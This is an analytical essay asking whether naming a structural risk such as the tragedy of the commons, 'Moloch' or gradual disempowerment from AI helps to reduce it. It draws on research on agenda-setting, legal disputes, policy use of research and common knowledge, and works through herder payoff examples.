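# Does naming and describing a structural risk help to reduce it?

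## Structural risks and what naming one could achieve

A structural risk is a danger that arises from the incentives and relations among many actors, so no single accident or ill will explains it. Overfishing, for example, can empty a sea even though no skipper wants that. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the idea to their field because companies and states that compete over AI may take risks that none of them would take without rivals.

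Researchers who write about structural risks often describe a trap that nobody controls, explain why each party in it behaves sensibly, name the trap, and end without saying who should do what. Readers disagree about whether this helps. Some say it does, because people cannot work on a problem they have no words for. Some say the description takes the place of action or convinces people that the trap has no way out. Others think a name helps only when it comes with a remedy. These are mostly claims about cause and effect, so evidence can bear on them if it is clear what kind of trap is meant and what would count as helping.

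### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) gave the standard account of structural risk from AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected to the habit of sorting the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt politics. An accident means a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, so the usual remedies also address that step, by punishing the culprit, restricting access to the tool, or training engineers to be more careful.

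Their test for a structural risk is to imagine that one person or firm had behaved differently. Much of the danger from misuse or an accident would then disappear, while the danger from a structural risk would stay about the same. They compare a structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set it off.

Technology and the situation in which people make decisions can shape each other. On one reading of 1914, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains worked as intended. Historians still argue about how much this mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. AI might similarly destabilise nuclear deterrence if it helped states track one another's missiles and submarines, because even a defensive state has a reason to escalate early if it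 doubts that it could strike back.

The situation can also shape the technology. When an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. By the usual definitions the crash was an accident, but its causes were largely structural. "Structural" is therefore better understood as a way of looking at events than as a separate category of them, and most real disasters probably mix bad incentives with some incompetence or malice.

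### Ten herders and a pasture

The simplest structural trap is a collective action problem, in which each actor does best by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all make it. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gives the most famous example, a shared pasture, which Hardin adapted from a pamphlet William Forster Lloyd published in 1833. Hardin used the title phrase to name the ruin of a shared resource by users who each gain from taking more.

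Let ten herders share a field, and let one more animal be worth 1 to its owner. The animal also wears down the grass, and the damage comes to 1.5, which all ten herders bear in equal parts of 0.15. The owner gains 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, so he adds the animal. The group has gained 1 and lost 1.5, which leaves it 0.5 poorer. If all ten herders reason in this way, each of them gets 1 from his own animal and bears 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 in damage, and each ends 0.5 worse off than if nobody had added one. (Hardin himself put the gain at nearly +1 and the owner's share of the damage at a fraction of −1. The total damage must exceed the gain for the story to end badly, hence the 1.5.)

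| Result for one herder | The nine others hold back | The nine others each add an animal |
|---|---|---|
| He holds back | 0 | −1.35 |
| He adds an animal | +0.85 | −0.50 |

Adding an animal beats holding back by 0.85 in either column, so the herder gains nothing from knowing what his neighbours will do or that his predicament has a name. Naming it doesn't change the payoffs, but if the village charged 0.9 for each additional animal, adding one would leave him 0.05 worse off than holding back, and he would keep his herd as it is. Hardin proposed this kind of remedy, coercion agreed to by a majority of the people affected, and gave taxes and parking meters as examples. Contempt from the neighbours could also deter a herder if he minded it enough, and a name might help there, since a practice is easier to despise when it has one.

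Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019) point out in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* that Hardin's pasture example also excludes, by assumption, the possibility that people might communicate and find ways to cooperate. This matters a good deal here because naming a problem is a way of communicating about it.

Some traps are easier to escape than Hardin's. If a cheese buyer pays each herder a bonus of 1 for good grass, but only when all ten hold back, a herder who trusts the other nine does better to hold back as well (1 against 0.85), while one who distrusts them still does better to add an animal. The outcome then depends on what the herders believe about each other. A public description of the danger and the bonus could help by making them common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about them, knows that the others know, and so on. So the same article might be decisive or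 useless, depending on the payoffs.

### Two names for bigger traps

*Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gave this family of traps a vivid name. It comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch, the god of child sacrifice, stands for what is monstrous in modern civilisation. Alexander argues that incentives can keep a system going even when everyone inside it hates it. His fourteen examples include arms races, and clothing makers who would like to pay better wages but would lose business to a cheaper rival. In each, some competitors gain an advantage by giving up something else of value. The rest copy them or drop out, and in the end everyone has the same relative position as before but has lost what they gave up. Spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination through laws and customs have so far slowed this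 process. Alexander expects technology to wear these restraints away, and the only lasting escape he sees is a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition.

Alexander thinks these traps persist even when people understand them. He says that everyone familiar with corporate subsidies has come up with the same easy solution, to stop paying them, but officials who want campaign donations keep paying. On that view, a good description should change rather little by itself. He makes a narrower claim for his metaphor, that picturing the system as an agent makes people notice how far it is from being one.

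Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, calls this too pessimistic and argues that niceness can win if people are assumed to be 95% selfish rather than 100%. That is not enough in the pasture example. A herder who gave his neighbours' losses 5% as much weight as his own would still come out 0.78 ahead, and he would hold back only if he gave them at least about 63% as much. Mild kindness has better prospects where the same people meet repeatedly and can reward or shun one another.

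The second name, "gradual disempowerment", is specific to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system ever seizing power. It argues that the economy, culture and the state now serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without human labour and thought. In the United States about 60% of national income goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so firms need people both as workers and as customers. If machines do the work, wages shrink, and so does the power of consumers. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some states that live on oil already do. Firms that insist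 on close human oversight fall behind firms that do not. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's influence in the others, since companies can spend their new wealth on shaping law and opinion, and a state that pays everyone an income out of AI profits makes its citizens dependent on it when it no longer depends on them. By the end of this process, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not survive.

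*Gradual Disempowerment* offers only a partial remedy for the risk it describes. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence through mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, strengthening democratic procedures, and studying how a whole society of people and machines could stay in line with human interests. They expect the limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a country that gives up the gains from AI may fall behind one that takes them. The paper therefore contains a research programme and policy options, but hardly an instruction that a particular ministry or company could carry out. It also assumes that progress in AI will continue without interruption, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes.

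### From a name to an outcome

A label, meaning the name given to a situation rather than the facts of it, can influence people in several ways. Agenda-setting influences which problems the public and officials attend to. Framing influences how they understand a problem, through what its description stresses. The word "structural" is itself a form of framing. In a comment under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah observes that "accident" can sound like an accusation when a company has released a product (people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX), whereas "structural" sounds as if no person or organisation was in the wrong. A company that had switched off an emergency brake would therefore presumably prefer to have the resulting harm called structural.

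Critics of naming most fear fatalism, the belief that one's own or collective action cannot change an outcome. Hardin invited it in *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, the best-known part of his article, by borrowing the word "tragedy" from the philosopher Whitehead, who used it to mean the remorseless working of things and the futility of escape. Yet Hardin also proposed remedies such as taxes and parking meters, and in a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, he confined the inevitable ruin to an "unmanaged" commons, which implies that management could prevent it.

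Changing minds is still some way short of reducing a danger. Go back to the ten herders, and suppose that the village schoolteacher writes about the field in the local paper and calls its trouble "the extra cow". Four things must then happen before the grass benefits:

1. People take up the name. Herders start to say "the extra cow" when they talk about the field.
2. Decision-makers use it. The village council debates the extra cow.
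3. A decision changes because of it. The council votes for a charge on additional animals that it would otherwise not have voted for.
4. The outcome improves. Herds shrink and the grass grows back.

These are the four links between a name and an outcome, and any of them can fail. Herders may like the phrase while the council spends its meeting discussing the road. The council may quote the phrase in the preamble to a charge it had settled on months before, after a dry summer. Or the charge may pass and nobody counts the animals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that norms and institutions for dealing with structural risk need a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor those lines, and the political means to punish whoever crosses them. A name can help with the definition, but the council still needs someone to count the animals.

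So evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. One reader of Alexander's essay wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the name "Moloch" had fundamentally changed how they saw the world. This shows that one person took up the idea, but not that any official has decided anything differently because of it. In a story Hardin tells, the chain may break at a later link. One Christmas, the town of Leominster, Massachusetts, covered its parking meters to offer free parking just when spaces were scarcest. He took this as proof of how quickly people forget the logic of the commons, but he also suspected that the councillors had gained more votes than they lost. If so, they may have understood the logic and still had a reason to offer free parking.

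Experts on AI may be in a similar position. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 of them, found competitive dynamics among the most severe risks of the next five years. Respondents held AI developers and governance bodies mainly responsible for dealing with most risks, and the paper adds that, without outside constraints, those judged most responsible have structural reasons not to act. Evidently, many of the people who study a trap can recognize it while the incentives of the people inside it stay the same. Even if each of the four links in the chain had an even chance of holding once the previous one held, the whole chain would hold only one time in sixteen. Those odds might still justify an article about a large enough danger, but they are much lower than a phrase's popularity suggests.

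For each link, we also need to estimate what would have happened without the name. Suppose twenty villages have the same trouble, and a schoolteacher writes about the extra cow in ten of them. Six of those ten adopt a charge, but so do five of the other ten. The name then accounts for perhaps one charge, and with so few villages that one could be luck. Real cases usually lack a comparison group. In the 1970s, a few years after Hardin's phrase appeared, nations began to claim sole fishing rights out to two hundred miles from their coasts, as he recalled in his encyclopedia entry. But economists had written about fisheries as a commons before him (Frischmann and colleagues cite work from 1954), and coastal states had an obvious interest in keeping foreign boats away. People also tend to name problems that already worry them, so the same worry can lead to both a name and a reform.

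The estimate should also account for what the schoolteacher might have done with the evening instead, such as drafting a rule for the council. Naming a risk can even make it worse. A herder who had never thought of adding an animal may learn from the article that everybody else is doing it, and this may well lead him to buy another cow. His new belief is a descriptive norm, a belief about what most people do as distinct from what they approve of.

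## The argument that naming a risk changes what people do

People who think it useful to name risks could cite a herder who buys another cow because he has read that everybody else is doing so. He acted on what he read, so reading something else might lead him to sell one. They would also argue that the payoffs in a trap influence only people who have noticed it, and that most people don't notice most traps. Separate bodies of research on news coverage, legal disputes, officials' use of social science, and coordination games support this view to very different degrees.

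### Attention, and the events behind it

The most modest claim is that people cannot deal with a problem they aren't thinking about. Bernard Cohen, a scholar of the press and foreign policy, wrote that the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw tested this idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main issues were, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political news in the nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes that supplied almost all of the town's political information. The emphasis voters placed on the issues had a correlation of 0.967 with the emphasis in major news items and 0.979 with the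 emphasis in minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

The candidates emphasized different issues. Foreign policy made up 64% of the issue coverage of Hubert Humphrey's ticket and 26% of George Wallace's, while law and order made up 23% of Humphrey's and 52% of Wallace's. Voters who followed only their own candidate should therefore have listed different issues. But among the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate, answers matched the news as a whole better than the news about the preferred party in 18 of 24 comparisons.

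McCombs and Shaw say that their correlations do not prove that the press sets the agenda. They compared voters as a group with the news as a whole, so they could not show that any one person's concerns followed from what that person read. Their tables also list only five main issues, and a high correlation is easy to get with so few points. Ten years later, according to *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, researchers still disagreed about the direction of cause, and even about whether anyone had demonstrated an effect. That paper reports experiments on television news and concludes that its effects are more than minimal.

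Voters who learn from the news that foreign policy matters don't learn a new name for anything. But "law and order" was itself a loaded label, because using it partly implies what is wrong and what ought to be done. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes a later shift in the field from the prominence of issues to the attributes that the news attaches to them, which brings it close to the study of framing.

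The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones took the argument from voters to governments. In many areas of policy, on their account, a small circle of insiders decides most things, and outsiders leave it alone as long as they think well of the results. Baumgartner and Jones called the prevailing picture of a policy its image. When the image turns bad, critics can draw outsiders into the argument. The larger argument attracts more notice, and the notice attracts more people, some of whom sit in courts, committees or agencies that had not dealt with the matter before. One of their cases was the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems* gives the order of events they found: negative perceptions of nuclear power grew rapidly first, and the conflict widened afterwards. Congress abolished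 the commission in 1974. This is a better case for the power of description than Chapel Hill, because it runs as far as a changed decision. (The political scientist John Kingdon thought that attention leads to policy mainly when a remedy is ready. The critics of nuclear power had a simple one, which was to stop building reactors.)

One objection is that events changed people's minds, not the words used to describe them. People may have turned against reactors and described them harshly for the same reasons. McCombs and Shaw faced a similar objection, that voters and journalists were simply responding to the same events. They answered that voters could follow the campaign only through the media, because few people take part in one and fewer still see the candidates. That is a fair answer for presidential politics, and it probably also applies to dangers that nobody can observe from home, such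 as a rivalry between two laboratories. It is much weaker where people feel the harm themselves. Polls have shown a gap between support for nuclear power in general and support for a plant in one's own community, and a family living beside a proposed site hardly needs a newspaper to explain how the plant would affect them.

The timing is also inconclusive. American support for nuclear power was falling before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident cannot have started the decline, though earlier worries about cost or radiation might have. Support also rebounded after a burst of publicity died down, which suggests that attention can fade quickly. *Nuclear Energy* (2006) applied Baumgartner and Jones's model to fifty years of British nuclear policy and found some evidence for the model but also weaknesses in it.

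Describing a structural risk may matter most by influencing what people think an event is an example of. Commentators on the Uber crash attributed it to faulty machine vision, an explanation they already knew. If structural risk had been as familiar an idea as a faulty sensor, more of them might have asked about the company's rivals. On this view, a name helps most if people know it before the event, though it will seem useless until then.

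### Words for an injury

People can also suffer a harm for years without seeing it as one, and then news about it will not draw their attention. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divide the path from an injury to a legal dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means saying to oneself that an experience has been injurious, blaming means holding a person or organisation at fault, and claiming means asking the one at fault for a remedy. In their example, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a ground for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted. A worker could then blame his employer or the maker of the insulation and claim money.

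Most injuries drop out early on this path, according to Felstiner and colleagues, so the amount of disputing in a society may depend more on what people first perceive as an injury than on any later decision. They offer this as a conjecture and explain why it is hard to check. To count the workers who are ill without knowing it, a researcher must ask about their symptoms, and the question may be what tells them. (Supporters of naming might enjoy that difficulty, since it is the effect they believe in.)

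The philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that lacking a word for a harm can be an injustice. In the 1970s a professor sexually harassed a woman named Carmita Wood until she quit her job. When she applied for unemployment insurance she had to explain why she had left. As *Hermeneutical Injustice* retells the case, she found no words for it, wrote "personal reasons" and got nothing. Women planning a public meeting to protest such treatment then needed a name for it and settled on "sexual harassment". Fricker says that people's shared stock of concepts had "a lacuna" where the name should have been, and that a gap of this kind puts some people at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their own lives, because they cannot contest treatment they cannot describe.

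Wood's case also shows that a name needs more than coining to change what people do. Both Wood and the insurance forms lacked the concept, and if she alone had known the phrase, the clerk would probably still have refused her. In *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, which draws on 572 articles that apply or cite Felstiner's framework, Hammerslev concludes that institutions and the audiences with whom the injured person negotiates do much to determine which problems become disputes.

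This account fits structural risks badly at the step of blaming. Felstiner and colleagues count something as a grievance only if the injured person thinks someone is at fault and believes that something might be done, however unlikely. They distinguish grievances from complaints against no one in particular, "about the weather, or perhaps inflation". A danger that comes from everybody's incentives looks much like the weather in this respect, so people may name it and agree that it is dreadful but find nobody to blame.

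However, voters regularly punish governments for inflation, so it is odd to group it with the weather. No herder is to blame for the state of the field, but the council may well be to blame for having no rule about it, and Felstiner's definition allows a grievance against an organisation. A name can even help by moving blame off the wrong person. In another of Fricker's examples, Wendy Sanford first heard of postnatal depression at a women's meeting in the late 1960s. Within 45 minutes she understood that what she and her husband had blamed her for came partly from her body and partly from isolation, which she called a societal thing. A structural description does something similar. A skipper who learns that he overfishes because of how the quotas work may stop hating the other skippers and write to the ministry. Or he may just feel better about overfishing. Sanford's example doesn't show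 which he would do, because she had done nothing wrong.

New labels also carry old ideas. Maitra (2018), in *New Words for Old Wrongs*, argues that labels such as "sexual harassment" and "statutory rape" work by presenting an experience as a new instance of a wrong people already recognise, and that this distorts the experience. "Harassment" and "rape" expressed condemnation before anyone added the adjectives. Few such words fit structural risks, because most of our vocabulary of wrongdoing assumes a wrongdoer. The available labels are either neutral, and so motivate nobody, or imply a culprit, as "Moloch" does, and readers have to remember that the culprit is a figure of speech.

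### Influence that nobody cites

Officials may take up a description of a risk without realizing it. Carol Weiss, a specialist in how governments use research, called this the enlightenment function of research. In a 1977 article quoted in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, she wrote that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". This would be the natural way for a paper that explains a danger and recommends nothing to influence them.

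The evidence comes from interviews reported in Weiss's *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980). Weiss and two colleagues asked 155 people in senior posts at federal, state and local mental health agencies whether they consciously used social science in their work, and how. Only 7% described specific uses. One federal official said that his institute had changed its emphasis because of data showing that most alcoholics could be treated as out-patients. Half described general uses, such as keeping up with the field or setting directions. Another 10% said they used research all the time but could not say how, 22% said they did not use it consciously, and 11% said they never used it. Some had absorbed ideas more than findings. One psychiatrist recalled that an article on diagnosis and labelling had made him see that a label is not always in the patient's interest.

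Weiss thought these answers were vague because of how policy comes about. In a large organisation, policy often develops through small steps that staff in many offices take without much idea of the direction they are setting, rather than through a meeting where authorised people compare options and choose. By the time anyone ratifies the policy, it already exists. The staff have no occasion to cite an article, but they all act on some notion of what the problem is, so an idea could influence many of their steps without the minutes recording it.

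This makes the theory hard to prove wrong. Officials who can name a study they used support it, but so do officials who can't, because the influence is supposed to be unconscious. The 11% who deny any influence may not know where their ideas came from. Weiss remarks that even scientists, who have to cite their sources, find this hard to trace. Only 7% of officials tied research to something specific, while 89% reported some influence. The interviews don't show whether the real effect on policy lies between these figures or, if it does, where.

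Weiss considered whether her respondents were just being polite, but found their answers credible given the rest of the interviews. Some respondents were blunt, which supports her conclusion (one said, "I think it's garbage"). A more serious worry is that officials also reported looking for research to support positions they already held. One of them, when pushing a position, would "scurry around and find all the articles for it". In such a case, the official encounters the new vocabulary but would have made the same decision without it.

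To be testable, the theory would have to specify an idea, a group of officials and a period in advance. Agencies whose staff met the idea early should then change their practice sooner than similar agencies whose staff met it late, and the new vocabulary should appear in internal papers before the practice changes. If early and late agencies changed at the same time, something other than the idea was probably responsible. Weiss's interviews could not test this because they recorded only what officials believed about their own thinking. They do show that anyone who searches policy documents for citations will miss most of the use that officials report. A description should therefore not be dismissed just because no law mentions it, but the interviews don't show that it led to the law. *Evaluation's Impact*, MIT OpenCourseWare's notes from a later seminar with Weiss, lists among her questions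 why the meeting of research and policy works "so haphazardly", so she evidently did not think research influenced policy dependably.

### What changes when everyone knows that the others know

Each of these accounts concerns how a name affects one person's thinking, but a structural risk lies in what people expect of each other. Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that publicity helps solve coordination problems, in which each person wants to join an action only if others join too. A protest, for example, may be safe for a crowd but dangerous for three people. Telling each person privately is not enough to start the protest, because the call to join has to be common knowledge. Chwe gives the example of two colleagues on a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only with the other. If one of them cannot tell whether the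 other heard, he stays on the bus, even if both heard the shout.

Chwe uses this to explain why people hold ceremonies and rallies, why advertisers pay extra for popular programmes, and why councils sit in circles, where everyone can see that the others are paying attention. He also uses it to explain repetition, since someone who hears a thing repeated learns that others have probably heard it too. A short name can give people the same kind of information. A herder who hears his neighbour grumble about "the extra cow" learns that the neighbour has read the article.

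How much naming a risk can achieve depends on the payoffs. Suppose two herders must each decide whether to keep their animals off a worn pasture for a season. In the first game, the grass recovers only if both stay off it, and a herder who keeps grazing earns the usual payoff of 3 whatever the other does. In the second game, a prisoner's dilemma, a herder earns the most if he grazes while the other stays off.

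| Payoff to one herder | The other holds back | The other carries on |
|---|---|---|
| First game: he holds back | 4 | 0 |
| First game: he carries on | 3 | 3 |
| Second game: he holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Second game: he carries on | 5 | 1 |

Suppose one herder thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. In the first game, holding back is worth 4*p* to him on average and carrying on is worth 3, so he should hold back if *p* is above 0.75. If *p* is 0.7, holding back is worth only 2.8, so he will keep grazing, although he would much prefer that both held back. His neighbour may be making the same calculation about him. They can go on like this for years, each willing to hold back but not sure enough that the other will.

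Now suppose the schoolteacher puts her article through the letter boxes, and a herder who has read it thinks there is an 80% chance that his neighbour has read it too. If a neighbour who has missed the article will certainly carry on, then one who has read it must be about 94% likely to hold back for restraint to be the better choice (0.8 × 0.94 ≈ 0.75). If the chance that the neighbour has read it is below 75%, restraint is the worse choice even if a neighbour who has read it is certain to hold back. If she instead reads the article out in the square with both men present, each knows that the other has heard it and needs only 75% confidence that he will hold back. Restraint is harder to achieve in larger groups. If the payoff of 4 depended on ten herders, each would have to think it more than 75% likely that all nine others would hold back, which means about 97% for each of them if their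 choices were independent.

*Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) raises the objection that real groups never reach the ideal state of endless mutual knowledge, and rely on rough substitutes such as a face-to-face declaration. That is surely right, but it need not be fatal to the argument, because the arithmetic of the first game shows that the herders can act on much less than certainty. Chwe raises a more practical difficulty, which is that common knowledge also requires a shared system of symbols, so that each person knows how the others understand the message. If a reader takes "structural" to mean that governments must step in, and suspects that his rival takes it to mean that nobody is to blame, he has learned little about what the rival will do.

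In the second game none of this helps. Holding back is worth 3*p* and carrying on is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Carrying on is better by 1 + *p*, which is positive whatever he believes. This advantage grows as he becomes more confident that his neighbour will hold back, so if the article persuades him of that, he has more to gain from grazing.

A name alone could therefore help only in traps where people would already restrain themselves if they trusted the rest to do the same, and where enough of them hear it together. Chwe's protest is such a trap, but most of Alexander's examples are not. His clothing maker still gains by undercutting rivals who pay better wages, even if he knows they are sincere. A name would have to come with something that changes his payoffs, which could be as informal as his neighbours' opinion. In the grazing example, if contempt for cheating lowered a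 herder's payoff by 3 when he grazed and the other held back, that payoff would fall from 5 to 2. He would then do better to hold back if he thought the other more than 50% likely to do the same.

People in a trap may also be wrong about which game they are playing. Two governments in an arms race might each prefer mutual restraint to superiority but assume that the other wants superiority. They would then mistakenly act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. An accurate public description of what each side wants could let them stop building if both believed it. But if one of them did want superiority, an accurate description would confirm the other's fears, and both would keep building.

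## The argument that description replaces action or breeds fatalism

Critics of naming think that describing a structural risk often does no good and sometimes does harm, even when the facts are less bleak than in an arms race where a government really does want superiority. Their first complaint is that some readers enjoy understanding the risk so much that they feel they have done something about it. Their second is that other readers understand it and give up. Neither kind of reader acts, for example by going to a council meeting, but persuading them to would probably take something different in each case.

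### The contented reader

In *Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action* (1948), the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton described a "narcotizing dysfunction" of the mass media. People who spend their evenings on the news have less time for organised action. They also know the issues, have views on what ought to be done and discuss them with friends, so their consciences are clear and they mistake knowing about a problem for doing something about it. Lazarsfeld and Merton thought the effect surely existed, but that nobody had yet determined its size.

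Writing about structural risks seems prone to replacing action with understanding. Readers warned of a coming flood can at least put out sandbags, while an essay on why competitors ruin what they share leaves most readers with nothing to do except understand it. Understanding it is a pleasure because the same idea also explains school admissions and traffic.

The claim that description replaces action is stronger than the claim that awareness isn't enough, because it implies that describing a risk can reduce action. Suppose ten of a hundred villagers would have gone to the council meeting anyway. If the schoolteacher's article on the extra cow has no effect, ten still go, but if it replaces action, perhaps only six go because the other four stay at home after reading it. The article could also rouse seven of the other ninety, so that thirteen go and the village is better off. Lazarsfeld and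 Merton could therefore be right that description replaces action for some readers, even if the schoolteacher was right to publish.

Much of the evidence that critics cite supports only the weaker claim. *Stop Raising Awareness Already* (Christiano and Neimand, 2017) criticizes awareness campaigns for relying on the "information deficit model", the belief that people would act better if only they knew more. In 2011 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a blog post on surviving a zombie attack to encourage people to prepare for real disasters. More than 30,000 people tried to read it within minutes, which crashed the website. Julia Fraustino then ran an experiment in which people who saw similarly funny messages were less likely to prepare than people who saw serious ones. Both groups received information, so the result is stronger evidence against using jokes than against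 raising awareness.

Their case about fish comes closer to a structural risk. Jennifer Jacquet and Daniel Pauly examined campaigns that used labels to steer shoppers away from overfished species. The labels did not reduce demand, and they influenced only shoppers who already belonged to environmental organisations. They also gave sellers a reason to cheat. The campaigns failed, perhaps because they addressed shoppers rather than the skippers and fish merchants caught in the trap of overfishing. But this doesn't show that reading a label made shoppers feel excused from writing to the fisheries ministry.

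According to evaluations Christiano and Neimand mention, children who went through the original version of DARE, an American programme that sent police officers into schools to warn about drugs, were more likely to use drugs and alcohol later. This result fits the stronger claim, but the mechanism doesn't, since nobody supposes the children felt they had done their part. Some of the article's other figures need care. Christiano and Neimand write that 90% of children received the human papillomavirus vaccine before a political fight over making it compulsory, and that only 33% of girls did afterwards. By their own account, regulators approved the vaccine in the year the fight began, so the 90% must describe something else.

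Christiano and Neimand concede that awareness can be a critical step, and suggest that Americans might have talked less about income inequality in the 2016 election without the Occupy protests of 2011. They object to stopping there. They cite the publisher Bennett Cerf, who in 1932 wanted to print James Joyce's banned novel *Ulysses* in the United States. Instead of campaigning publicly against censorship, he and his lawyer had a man carry a copy through New York customs, stuffed with critical essays so that the court would have to admit them as evidence. They had timed the case to come before a judge known for defending free speech, and they won. Cerf needed to persuade only one person, who could lift the ban. Someone who writes about a race between states can rarely find such a person, which is a reason to expect less from the writing but also partly justifies addressing everybody.

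### The researcher's evening

Description can also take the place of action in the writer's life. In a follow-up, *The Science of What Makes People Care*, Christiano and Neimand say that social service organisations spend millions of dollars a year on informing people and waste much of it. The forum post *i am anti awareness and you should be too* explains why we should expect such waste. Raising awareness is easy and fun, advertises the identity of whoever does it, and is the obvious thing to do. People therefore choose it for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. (The post allows that it makes sense to do what one already knows how to do, other things being equal.)

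Researchers have their own reasons to prefer description. One person can write an account of why skippers overfish and decide when it is finished. Anyone who drafts a fishing quota needs catch data, legal advice and the consent of people who will hate it, and the quota may then fail in public. If journals and colleagues reward both pieces of work about equally, the researcher is better off writing the account, whether or not it reduces overfishing.

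The usual reply is that describing and acting are often different people's jobs. If the schoolteacher cannot draft a by-law, the village has not lost one because she wrote an article. Someone who is good at explaining problems may do more by explaining them to the clerk than by trying to do the clerk's job. This is reasonable, and it fits Weiss's finding that officials more often report that research influenced them in a general way than in a specific one. But it assumes that a clerk exists and reads the article. Lloyd published his pamphlet on the pasture in 1833, and Hardin made the idea famous only 135 years later. The reply also fails where description and action compete for the same money. A foundation that pays for another paper on why nations cannot cooperate has less to spend on working out how they might monitor an agreement.

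### An excuse for the people inside

In the same essay, Lazarsfeld and Merton credited the media with a more useful effect. Many people privately tolerate a breach of some norm until a newspaper exposes it, and then they have to take a side in public. This supports the case for naming a risk, but the effect requires a breach and someone who committed it, so it doesn't apply when the risk is described as the result of everyone behaving sensibly.

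Critics on the political right make this point about racism. The Patriot Post's *‘Raising Awareness’ Isn’t Helping Much* (2017), an opinion column, complains that accusations of institutional racism seldom come with allegations against particular police officers, which the public could examine before deciding whether to call for consequences. The column is partisan, and it assumes there is always a particular officer to find, which a structural explanation disputes. Its practical worry about individual accountability is harder to dismiss. Uber's engineers had structural reasons for switching off the emergency brake, but they still switched it off, and future engineers in that position could cite a structural explanation as an excuse.

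However, people found excuses before they had the theory. Hardin's 1968 article describes a factory owner whose land runs to the middle of a stream and who has difficulty seeing why he shouldn't muddy the water flowing past his door. His excuse comes from ordinary ideas about property. A structural account weakens it by showing that those ideas protect a field well enough but favour the pollution of a stream.

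Explaining an incentive doesn't oblige anyone to forgive the person who follows it. Hardin observes that a bank robber treats the bank as if it were a commons. Nobody tries to stop him solely by appealing to his sense of responsibility, and nobody thinks the explanation is a defence in court. The law already forbids robbery, whereas a herder who adds an animal to a common pasture breaks no rule. He has a decent excuse for adding it, since he would lose by holding back alone. But he has no such excuse for voting against a charge that would bind every herder, because the charge would leave him better off. A structural account therefore shifts responsibility from adding the animal to voting against the charge. Similarly, if a firm blames its rivals for the risks it takes but doesn't support a rule that would bind them too, it was probably not as trapped as it claimed.

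### The prophecy that comes true

The argument that describing a risk leads readers to despair can also draw on Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells the story of the Last National Bank, which was solvent until a rumour spread that it was not. Depositors each tried to save their own money by withdrawing it, and the bank failed. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which then makes the false idea true. His example of two nations that believe war between them is "inevitable" is more relevant here. Each answers the other's moves with "defensive" moves of its own, arms pile up, and the expectation helps to bring about the war.

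In the earlier version of the pasture example, restraint is worth 4 to each herder if all ten hold back and nothing otherwise, while grazing is always worth 3. A herder who is 97% sure of each of his nine neighbours gives restraint a 76% chance of success, which makes it worth 3.04 to him, so he holds back. He then reads an article claiming that shared pastures always go bare, and his confidence in each neighbour drops to 95%. The chance of success falls to 63% and the value of restraint to 2.52. This small loss of trust is enough to make him graze his animals again, and the ruined grass will then seem to prove the article right. Merton calls this a "reign of error", since the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof.

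In a prisoner's dilemma the same article does less damage, because the herder would have grazed anyway. Gloom therefore weakens restraint most in the traps where a public description could help most. Elsewhere it can still discourage people from seeking a remedy. Suppose a charge would save each herder the 0.5 he loses when everyone adds an animal, and he loses 0.05 by spending an evening at the council. He should go if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that his presence will decide the matter. If an essay on the power of incentives lowers his estimate from 15% to 5%, he stays at home, and perhaps the others who might have carried the vote do too.

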